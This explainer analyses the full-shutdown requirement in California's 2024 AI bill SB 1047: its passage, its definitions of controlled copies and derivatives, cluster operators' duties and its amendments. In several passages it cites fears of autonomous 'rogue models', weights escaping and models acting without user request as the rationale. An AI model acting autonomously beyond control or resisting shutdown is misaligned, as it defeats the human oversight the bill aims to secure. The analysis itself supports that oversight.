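# The full shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047

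## What was SB 1047, and why did it ask for a way to shut models down?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies building the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model above its size threshold. A full shutdown meant, roughly, halting the training run, the finished model and every copy still under the developer's control.

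### Sponsors and passage

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In a joint press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they counted among its supporters more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several large unions, and more than 70 academic researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had called the bill good on balance. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

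Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Lawmakers amended it ten times before the final votes, according to the bill history on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). No member voted against the bill in any of its three Senate committees, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 11–3 in mid-August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

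Press reports give other numbers for those last two votes. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and Ghaffary (2024), a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried, both give 41–9 in the Assembly. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gives 41–7 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The official record for the Assembly, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), names the 48 members in favour and the 16 against. Forty-one is the smallest majority in an 80-seat chamber, so the reporters probably took the count when the bill reached that number, before the remaining members had recorded their votes.

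### Weights, fine-tuning and who holds a copy

Much of the argument over the shutdown clause was about who has a copy of a model. A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The enrolled text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training starts with numbers that do nothing useful and changes them little by little, using an enormous amount of text or other data, until the outputs are good. Training accounts for nearly all of the expense. Afterwards, anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

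Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. It costs far less than making the original model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, roughly compared the amounts of data involved. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, noticeably changing a model's behaviour takes about one 65-millionth of the original data.

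A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so that customers can send requests to the model but never receive the weights. The company can then block a customer, change the model or switch it off for everyone. Or the developer can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them. Such a model is open-weight, though many people in the 2024 debate said "open-source". Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no practical way to get them back. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned plain-language guide to the bill, therefore treats copies that other people run after a release as outside the developer's control.

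The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw benefits and dangers both in publishing models and in keeping them on a company's servers. Independent experts can examine how published models work, but people with bad intentions can alter them just as freely. Models kept on a company's servers are harder to misuse, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

A model's weights can also leave a company without its consent. The bill listed the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of weights among the safety incidents that a developer had to report to the state's Attorney General. A developer could not shut down a stolen copy running on a thief's machines, so the bill separately required developers to protect the weights.

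### Which models, and which harms

The bill applied only to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication) and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated had a theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

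The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models in existence in June 2024 were at about a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was written for the next generation. The committee acknowledged that 10^26 was a guess about where danger begins, because a smaller model might be capable of great harm and one of that size might be harmless. The bill let the Government Operations Agency, a state administrative body, change the computation thresholds by regulation from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

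These thresholds also determined who was responsible as the "developer". This was whoever did the initial training, or whoever fine-tuned a covered model beyond the higher limit. Anyone who did less fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, and the original developer had to plan for what these others might turn its model into. The committee doubted that this was feasible. A limit of 3×10^25 operations lets other people add nearly a third of the computation used to train a model at the threshold, and far less than that is enough to change how a model behaves.

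The bill was about rare, very large disasters, which it called critical harms. It counted a harm as critical only if the model caused it or materially enabled it, and it described four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
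- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have violated it just because its model repeated a public chemistry textbook.

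Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, put the shutdown capability in place, and write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol describing when it would use that capability. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer then had to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, submit yearly statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

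### The case for a shutdown capability

Supporters mostly defended the bill as a whole. The press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action focuses on safety testing, weapons and cyberattacks, and does not mention shutdown. The reasons for the shutdown requirement have to be pieced together from the bill's text and the committee's analysis.

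According to one of the legislative findings at the start of the bill, future AI development may help people create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction and tools for cyberattack, if AI is "not properly subject to human controls". The legislature had already endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2018, which include keeping AI under human control. The 23 principles came out of a 2017 conference of researchers and others.

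The finding only partly justifies a full shutdown, though, because it concerns people who misuse a model. If someone misuses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can close that person's account and leave everyone else's running. A shutdown by the developer won't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights. Stopping every copy at once makes most sense if the fault lies in the model and nobody can be sure which copies are safe.

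The other fear behind the bill was that people would lose control of AI systems that act on their own, and the text is fairly explicit about it. The definition of critical harm includes harm from a model that acts with little supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The first item in the definition of a safety incident is a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published that month, which warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The committee presented the amended bill as a framework for oversight in response to that danger, and used the phrase "rogue models" when it described the shutdown duty. It also objected to a phrase in an earlier draft that excluded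 harms a person could have caused about as easily without the model. It pointed out that this wording might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it.

On this reading, the clause was a fallback in case the developer's pre-release tests missed something, since the bill's other safeguards depended on those tests being right. This reading also explains why the shutdown capability had to exist before training began, and why the definition of a full shutdown covered the training run itself.

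The weakness of this argument in 2024 was that it concerned models nobody had yet built. The committee itself thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. In response, it quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which argued that AI moves faster than policymaking and that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. Whether that is persuasive depends on how burdensome the precaution is. The committee held that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", and the shutdown duty does look modest for a company that runs its model only on its own servers, since the bill left the method of shutting down to the developer, according to the section-by-section summary.

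On cost, the committee argued in part that large developers were already doing much of what the bill asked. It said the required risk assessments matched procedures "these developers already claim to implement". That claim covers testing. For the shutdown capability, the committee instead offered the reassurance that the duty applied only to models developers themselves control. Wiener's statement in the sponsors' press release has the same scope. He credited the large laboratories with "admirable commitments to monitor and mitigate these risks" and argued that a law was necessary because nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. Neither passage names a company that had promised to be able to shut a model down. Existing practice therefore supports the bill's testing duties much better than its shutdown requirement, which rested on the fear of losing control of a model.

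## What would a developer have had to be able to shut down?

Section 22603(a)(2)(A) of the enrolled bill would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. Section 22602(k) defines a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model that a developer controls, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

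A covered model derivative is usually just a copy of a covered model. Section 22602(f) lists unmodified copies, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning (such as connecting them to new tools or removing their safeguards), copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The wording on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting mistake. Since unmodified copies count, a company running a thousand identical copies of its model to serve customers would have had to be able to stop them all.

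The definition did not require a developer to delete the weights, so the developer could shut a model down, work out what had gone wrong and start it again. The definition also had no geographic limit. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's reading of the final bill, noted that nothing in the text limited the bill's duties to developers or models located in California, and described this as a possible ground for a legal challenge. The shutdown requirement therefore covered copies on a developer's servers in Ireland as well as copies in Sacramento.

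It is less clear whether a company with two covered models had to be able to stop both at once. Gibson Dunn and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describe a shutdown of all the covered models in a developer's control, while Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, describes a shutdown of each covered model. The bill's text supports either reading, because it refers to "a covered model" in the singular but to "all" derivatives, without limiting these to derivatives of that one model. A developer could have satisfied both readings by building a separate switch for each model, so the question probably mattered little in practice.

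A developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before training began. The bill did not explicitly require the developer to maintain it afterwards, but section 22603(d) required a yearly re-evaluation of the "capabilities" the developer had put in place, which would make little sense if the developer could let them lapse. No provision specifically required the developer to test the capability.

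### Critical infrastructure and federal contracts

Shutting down a widely used model can itself do damage, so section 22603(a)(2)(B) would have required that, "when enacting a full shutdown", the developer take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defines critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state", so a blackout in Nevada might not count.

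Gibson Dunn summarises this provision as something to consider in deciding whether to shut down. The text is narrower, because it applies "when enacting" a shutdown, which suggests that the developer has already decided to shut down and is choosing how to do it. A developer might warn a power company first, or leave the version inside the company's control software running until operators could take over by hand. The provision's reference to "particular covered model derivatives" is consistent with this reading. On Gibson Dunn's reading, the same risk could be a reason not to shut down at all. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves so much to the developer's judgement that a court might have accepted either approach.

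Section 22603(j) also exempted a product or service from the developer's duties to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. The exception applied to the contracted product or service rather than to the model itself, so if a developer sold the same model to the Department of Defense and to the public, the bill still applied to the public version.

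It is hard to construct a contract that would have cancelled the shutdown duty. Suppose an agency's contract forbids the developer to interrupt service without the agency's consent. That term restricts the use of a shutdown switch, but the developer can still have one, so the term does not strictly conflict with a duty to have the capability. A contract that banned any means of remote shutdown, for example because the model runs on a classified network, would conflict with the duty, but the developer might not control that copy anyway. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, a provision-by-provision reading of the near-final text, thought the exception only stated what was already true.

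The bill did not cover government bodies. A developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined to include individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A federal agency that trained a large model itself would have had no duties under the bill.

### "Promptly" and "controlled"

The bill has fifteen definitions, and neither "promptly" nor "controlled" is among them.

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", but set no deadline in hours or days. It did set deadlines for other duties, giving a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident and 30 days to publish a material change to its safety and security protocol. In the same weeks the legislature passed SB 942, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) explains that SB 942 gave a company 96 hours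 to revoke a licence after learning that the licensee had disabled the labels. In SB 1047, "promptly" applied to carrying out the shutdown, so it did not limit how long a developer could take to decide on one.

The vagueness of "promptly" has some advantages. Stopping a training run might take minutes, while safely withdrawing a model from a hospital's systems might take days, so no single deadline would suit both. Section 22603(i) would have made the word somewhat more specific over time, since it told developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But developers would only have had to consider the guidance, which thezvi called a weak standard.

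"Controlled" matters more, because it determines which copies the duty covered. The word has to refer to something that exists before the developer builds a shutdown switch. It could mean possession, where the copy runs on machines or accounts the developer manages. It could also mean legal authority, where the developer has a right to decide what happens to the copy even if somebody else is running it. If "controlled" meant that the developer is able to stop the copy, which is one natural reading, developers would only have to be able to stop the copies they could already stop. A company that built no switch would then control nothing and would comply.

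The two meanings give the same result for most copies but differ for licensed ones. The choice between them would also have affected which derivatives a developer had to secure against theft and which it had to include in incident reports, because the same word limits those duties.

### Having a switch and having to use it

The shutdown clause required a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but not to carry one out. The rules on using that capability have to come from other parts of section 22603.

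The nearest thing to a trigger for a full shutdown was section 22603(a)(3)(H), which required the safety and security protocol to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer chose these conditions, and the bill set no minimum. Section 22603(a)(3) listed what a protocol had to contain, which, as thezvi explained, ruled out the meaningless protocols that the definition alone would have allowed. On shutdown, though, the list required a description of the developer's own conditions, which could have been very narrow.

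A developer would have had to follow the shutdown conditions it wrote. Section 22603(a)(4) required it to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written" and to put senior staff in charge of this. A developer whose protocol promised a shutdown if a model copied itself to outside servers, but which kept the model running after that happened, would have violated this requirement. However, the developer could have changed the conditions. The bill required a yearly review and a written procedure for amendments, and it gave the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so a company could have loosened a condition weeks before telling the public.

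Section 22603(c) is the only provision that might have forced a developer to stop a model regardless of what the developer's protocol contained. It barred a developer from using a covered model or derivative, or making one available for commercial or public use, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The provision is less simple when the risk comes to light after release, although *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (Anstey and Breslin, 2024), an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, called it "rather self-explanatory".

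Inside Global Tech and Davis Wright Tremaine grouped section 22603(c) with the pre-deployment requirements, while thezvi grouped it with the duties that continue after deployment. The wording favours thezvi's reading, because the preceding subsection, on testing and safeguards, opens with the word "before" and section 22603(c) does not. A company that sells access over the internet makes its model available every day, so it would break the rule on the first day that it kept selling access to a model with an unreasonable risk.

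Suppose a model has been on sale for six months when testers find that it gives working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and that no filter blocks them. The developer would have had to withdraw the model from customers, but that is still less than a full shutdown.

- The bar in section 22603(c) does not apply to use exclusively related to training the model or to its "reasonable evaluation". Training could continue, and so could running the model in the laboratory to study it.
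- The bar applies only while the risk is unreasonable. A developer that found a working filter, or that could withdraw one dangerous derivative and leave the rest, would not have had to stop everything.

The case that best explains why the clause existed is a model that begins to act on its own during training. Because of the exemption for training, section 22603(c) would not have required the developer to halt that run. The developer's own protocol might have, if it included such a condition. A court could perhaps also have read a duty to stop into section 22603(a)(8), which set a general duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, but no provision made a duty to stop explicit.

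### Eight copies of one model

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million, clearly making it a covered model. Different people now hold copies, and Alder is still training one of them.

A developer had to be able to stop training. The definition of a full shutdown lists "the training of a covered model" first, without requiring that the developer control the model. It applies even before a model has used 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model. The duty begins before training does, so the definition has to include any model the developer intends to train past that threshold.

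The copy on Alder's own servers is "a covered model controlled by a developer" under any meaning of control. The definition does not require the copy to have customers, so one that only Alder's staff use would also count.

The requirement also covers the copy that Alder runs on a rented cloud. The cloud company owns the machines, but "controlled" describes the model. Alder manages the account, decides what runs on it and can end the job, so it has both possession and legal authority in the relevant sense.

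It is hard to say whether the requirement would have covered a copy licensed to a business customer. Suppose a bank has the weights on its own machines, under a contract that lets Alder cancel the licence. The copy is certainly a derivative, either unmodified or combined with the bank's software. If control means possession, the bank has it and the clause does not apply. If control means legal authority, Alder has at least some, and it would have had to build a technical means of using that authority promptly, such as a licence key that the software checks every hour. The text does not settle which meaning applies. SB 942 explicitly covered licensees and set out what the licensor had to do about them, but SB 1047 has no such provision. On either reading, a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up rights over the copies it licensed.

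If Alder publishes the weights and a stranger downloads them, the stranger's copy is also a derivative because it is an unmodified copy. The clause does not cover it, however, because it is not "controlled by a developer". Alder would still have had to be able to stop the copies on its own servers. thezvi called this exclusion of downloaded copies a special exemption for open-weight developers.

If a stranger fine-tunes the downloaded copy for $5,000, the original developer still doesn't control it, so the clause doesn't cover that version. The stranger has no shutdown duty either, because $5,000 is far too little spending to make someone a developer.

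The result is different if another company, Birch, downloads the weights and fine-tunes them with 4×10^25 operations at a cost of $40 million. That passes both fine-tuning thresholds, so Birch's version is a new covered model under section 22602(e). Birch is a developer under section 22602(i) and must have its own shutdown capability in place before it starts the fine-tuning. But Birch's fine-tuning is also "the training of a covered model", and that item in the definition of full shutdown isn't limited to training the developer controls. Read literally, Alder's full shutdown would therefore include stopping Birch's work. Alder has no way to do that, and it is safe to assume that nobody meant to require it.

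The stolen copy is an unmodified copy and therefore a derivative, but the thief holds it. If "control" means possession, the shutdown requirement does not cover that copy. If it means legal authority, Alder arguably still controls the copy, because it still owns whatever rights it had in the weights. A court would be unlikely to accept that argument, because it would require Alder to do something impossible. The bill addressed theft through a separate duty to secure the weights, which explicitly covered sophisticated attackers.

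### Fine-tuned copies that fit no category

The wording for fine-tuned derivatives matters when the developer holds the fine-tuned copy itself. A developer might spend $200,000 fine-tuning its own model for customer service, or let a customer fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer plainly controls such a copy, but a full shutdown includes it only if it is also a covered model or a derivative. The wording doesn't affect any of the eight answers, because the cheap fine-tune in the example belongs to a stranger.

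Under section 22602(f)(3) of the California Legislature's text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The computation figure is a maximum and the dollar figure is a minimum, whereas the definition of a new covered model uses both figures as minimums.

| Computation used in fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
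|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 operations or more | New covered model | Neither |
| Fewer than 3×10^25 operations | Derivative | Neither |

Nearly all fine-tuning is in the right-hand column. Read literally, the bill would have required a developer to be able to shut down a copy it had fine-tuned for $11 million but not one it had fine-tuned for $1 million, even though a tiny amount of fine-tuning is enough to change how a model behaves.

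The category of fine-tuned derivatives could also have disappeared. A fine-tune counts as a derivative only if it costs more than $10 million and uses no more than 3×10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the range that qualifies is 10^25 to 3×10^25 operations. As computing gets cheaper, the lower end of that range moves up. Once the price has fallen by two-thirds, 3×10^25 operations cost $10 million, and no fine-tune can meet both conditions. thezvi expected the price to fall that far by January 2027. The Government Operations Agency could then have restored the category by raising the limit on operations.

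The unofficial text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), has the same wording. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows it in both the amended bill of 22 August and the enrolled bill, so both houses voted on it. It was probably still an accident. In June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition had the ceiling on computation but no cost condition, so every fine-tune below the ceiling was a derivative. thezvi lists the $10 million floor among the August amendments. The drafters seem to have added the same phrase about cost to both definitions. The phrase works in the definition of a covered model, where it makes the test harder to meet, but it should have been reversed in the definition of a derivative to include every fine-tune that misses either threshold.

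Lawyers who summarised the bill that September dealt with the passage in four different ways. Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced it without comment. Inside Global Tech reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3×10^25 operations as well as $10 million, which would make it identical to a new covered model. Pillsbury (2024) counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Anstey and Breslin left fine-tuned copies out of their summary of the definition. The section-by-section summary matches Pillsbury's reading, since it describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. thezvi in effect agrees, writing that fine-tunes below $10 million stay the original developer's responsibility.

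A court could have brought cheaply fine-tuned copies within the requirement in several ways. It could have used the next item in the list, a copy "combined with other software". A model on sale to the public nearly always runs inside other software, and section 22602(f)(3) refers to a fine-tuned model as "a copy of a covered model", so a cheaply fine-tuned copy in a chat application would qualify. Or it could have held that the copy is still a covered model, because the original training and the fine-tuning together used more than 10^26 operations. That argument goes too far, since it would make the separate rule for expensive fine-tunes redundant. Most simply, the court could have concluded that the legislature had made a mistake, because the rest of the bill treats cheap fine-tuning as important. A developer's protocol had to explain how its tests covered the risks from changes made after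 training, and the bill's definition of such changes includes fine-tuning of any size.

The shutdown duty would probably have covered a developer's own cheap fine-tunes, though a company facing a lawsuit would have had a respectable argument that it did not. That argument could not have excluded the company's whole product line. Developers normally fine-tune a model before they first release it, and if that step took a covered model outside the bill, the bill would have covered almost nothing on sale. thezvi counted a developer's own fine-tuning towards the $100 million training cost, which treats the released model as the covered model itself.

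### The switch at the data centre

The bill also required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power, which it called operators of computing clusters, to be able to shut down customers' resources. Under section 22604(a)(6), when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator had to have written policies and procedures for promptly enacting a full shutdown of any resources in use to "train or operate models under the customer's control".

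In this provision, "full shutdown" has to mean turning off the customer's share of the cluster, as it would in ordinary speech. The bill's defined meaning cannot apply because it is about models, and this provision is about machines. Gibson Dunn and the June committee analysis both describe the duty as covering computing power used to train covered models, but the enrolled text also covers computing power used to operate models, and it refers to "models" of any kind. If a customer whose usage triggered the duty was also running a hundred small models on the same cluster, the operator had to be able to stop those too.

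This gave the bill a second way to stop some of the copies in the example, regardless of who had made them. If Alder rented a large cluster, both Alder and the cloud company would have needed to be able to carry out a shutdown. If Birch did its fine-tuning on a rented cluster, the operator might have been able to stop Birch's version, which Alder could not do. An operator might even have been able to stop a stolen copy, if the thief was renting at sufficient scale.

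A cluster operator's shutdown duty would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and few customers would have used that much. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so most people running a downloaded or stolen copy would never have met this condition. A company that trained on its own machines had no customer, so only the developer's duty would have applied to it. The condition also has no time limit. A customer using one per cent of the smallest regulated cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three years, and it isn't clear whether that customer would have met the condition from the start, at the end or never.

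The exception for federal contracts did not cover operators, because Section 22603(j) limits only "this section", which sets out the developer's duties. The operators' duties are in the next section. The bill also did not require operators to consider critical infrastructure, although a cluster running a hundred models for one customer could support a good deal of it.

As with developers, the bill required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown but did not oblige them to do so, although Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that they would have to act to stop large training runs "if necessary". It gave operators even less guidance than developers on when to use the capability. They did not have to set out conditions for a shutdown, and nothing like section 22603(c) barred them from serving a customer whose model had become dangerous. thezvi thought the duty cheap and sensible, and reported that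 the main objection was that checking on customers is a federal job. Unless a court ordered a shutdown, the operator would have decided whether to carry one out, typically for a customer spending more than $100 million.

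## How did the definition change between February and August 2024?

The definition of a full shutdown changed on 5 June, 20 June and 19 August 2024. By the end, a developer had to be able to stop far fewer copies of a model than the spring wording suggested. The duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown also came to cover more models, because the Assembly removed an exemption that had released some developers from it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the bill went through twelve printed versions. The Senate amended it on 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April and 16 May, and the Assembly on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, according to the header of the enrolled bill in the California Legislature's records and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

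| Text of | What a full shutdown included | Covered models exempt from the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Every copy and derivative on computers held by "a person" | Those whose developer could rule out hazardous capabilities |
| 5 June | Copies on computers held by a developer of original models or by a cluster operator, except under standard licences | Those whose developer could give reasonable assurance that they lacked hazardous capabilities |
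| 20 June | "Any" of: the training run, the covered model, the derivatives a developer controls | None |
| 19 August | "All" of: the training run, the covered model a developer controls, the derivatives a developer controls | None |

### Did the spring definition reach downloaded copies?

In the California Legislature's text of 8 April, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, its copies and its derivative models on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included rented machines ("remotely provided by agreement"). The 8 April amendments did not delete any words from this definition, so it was already in the bill in March and may well date from February.

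A derivative model was a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only models trained entirely independently fell outside that category. If a hobbyist downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it at home, the result was a derivative model, no matter how much the hobbyist had changed.

Whether the original developer had to be able to stop the hobbyist's copy depends on the words "a person" in the shutdown definition. The bill counted any individual or company as a person, and the definition didn't tie this person to the developer, so it covered a hobbyist in possession of a computer. The drafters also used narrower wording when they meant only the developer, as in the paragraph just before the shutdown duty, which required protection against the escape of weights "from the developer's custody".

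Other parts of the definition suggest a narrower meaning of "a person". If it meant anybody, the phrase about custody, control or possession would exclude almost nothing, since nearly every computer is in somebody's possession. It would exclude only computers held by governments, because the definition of a person leaves governments out. Courts generally avoid readings that make words pointless. A rented server is also already in the possession of the company that rents it out, so the drafters had no reason to mention rented machines unless they were thinking of one particular person's machines and wanted to include the ones that person rented.

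The bill came to place shutdown duties on both developers and operators of computing clusters, and it used one definition for both. "A person" may have been a clumsy way of referring to whichever of them was carrying out the shutdown. When the Assembly replaced those words in June, it named only developers and operators.

Read literally, the spring definition covered copies that strangers had downloaded, although the drafters probably did not intend it to. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, was among the critics who said that the requirement was incompatible with open models, and the literal text supported them. thezvi argued that the narrower reading had been intended all along, and the structure of the definition supports that. But a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not have relied on a court to prefer the structure to the plain words.

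A court might not have found the literal reading absurd, either. No developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, but a developer can avoid the problem by never publishing the weights. The literal reading would have effectively banned publishing any covered model that was not exempt, which is a severe rule but one that a company could have obeyed.

The definition still included the words "a person" when the Senate passed the bill in May. All the changes that narrowed the clause came in the Assembly.

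### The amendments of 5 June

The bill's 5 June text replaced "a person" with "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model developer is, roughly, a company that trained its own model instead of adapting someone else's. The definition now excluded a hobbyist's home computer, because a hobbyist neither develops original models nor operates a large cluster.

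The new wording could still cover some downloaded copies. Many people run open-weight models on servers rented from large cloud companies, and those servers are in the possession of "a person that operates a computing cluster". The new wording also referred to "a" nonderivative model developer, just as the old wording had referred to "a" person. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the earlier example, published its weights and a rival laboratory downloaded them. The rival's machines would also be in the possession of a nonderivative model developer, so on a literal reading, Alder would still have to be able to stop the rival's copy.

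The Assembly dealt with these cases by adding a second paragraph to the definition. A full shutdown no longer included stopping a covered model that someone had access to under "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", if the parties had not negotiated it separately. This excluded copies held under a standard licence open to anyone who accepts its terms, which is how most open-weight models are released. The exclusion would not have covered a bank that had negotiated its own contract for a copy.

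The exclusion may also have been too broad. People who use a chatbot through a website normally accept standard, non-negotiated terms. If those terms counted as a licence, the exclusion covered a model running on the developer's own servers, which the clause most obviously had to include. The wording allowed this reading, although a court would probably have rejected it.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient" in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. The Chamber misquoted the licence exclusion, writing "created" where the bill has "granted". Its larger objection was that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing models at all.

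### The amendments of 20 June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and proposed replacing the whole definition. It acknowledged that the requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The new text, which the Legislature printed on 20 June, struck both paragraphs of the old definition, including the licence exclusion added only two weeks earlier. It defined a full shutdown as the cessation of operation of the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

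The old definition did not mention training. It concerned the operation of a covered model, which the bill defined by the computation used to train it, so a half-trained model was arguably not covered yet. The June wording removed that doubt and was broader than the old one in this respect.

The word "control" also changed its object. In the spring and on 5 June, the definition depended on who had custody, control or possession of the *computers*, but from 20 June it depended on who controlled the *copy*. In the earlier example, a bank runs Alder's model on its own machines under a negotiated contract. Alder does not control those machines, so the paragraph about computers would not have covered the copy on them. The change made Alder's contractual rights over the copy relevant, which created the uncertainty about licensed copies that remained in the final bill.

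A lawyer could use the discarded wording to argue either side. The licence exclusion of 5 June treated standard and negotiated licences differently, which suggests that somebody thought a negotiated licence might give a developer enough influence over a copy to bring it within the duty. But the Assembly struck that paragraph without replacing it. It also dropped "custody" and "possession" and kept only "control", so a court might infer that merely holding a copy was no longer the test.

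The committee said it rewrote the definition to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, which the new wording did, and to let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself. It told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". That was correct, but the amendment was hardly needed to make it true. The earlier definition was written entirely in terms of computers and storage devices, and neither version told developers how to carry out a shutdown.

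The same June amendments separated the duties of cluster operators and developers. Until then, operators had to be able to enact a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", and the shared definition suited them because it was about machines. The amendments removed the reference to an emergency and required operators to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models. The amended text still used the phrase "full shutdown" for this, which created the mismatch between the operators' provision and the definition in the final bill.

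A small change to the safety and security protocol clause weakened it somewhat. In the spring, a protocol had to describe "the conditions that would require the execution of a full shutdown". From 20 June, it had to describe the conditions under which a developer "would enact" one. The developer chose the conditions in both versions, but the earlier wording implied that a shutdown was compulsory once they were met. In the final bill, a shutdown is compulsory only because a separate rule requires the developer to implement its protocol as written.

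The 3 July amendments did not change the definition. They only replaced a reference in the operators' provision to a customer's "administered models" with "models under the customer's control".

### The exemption that ended the duty

Until 20 June, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty by concluding that its model was not dangerous. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary published on 20 February, reported that the introduced bill required developers to make certain safety determinations before training. In the California Legislature's text of 8 April, this was a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes people might make after training.

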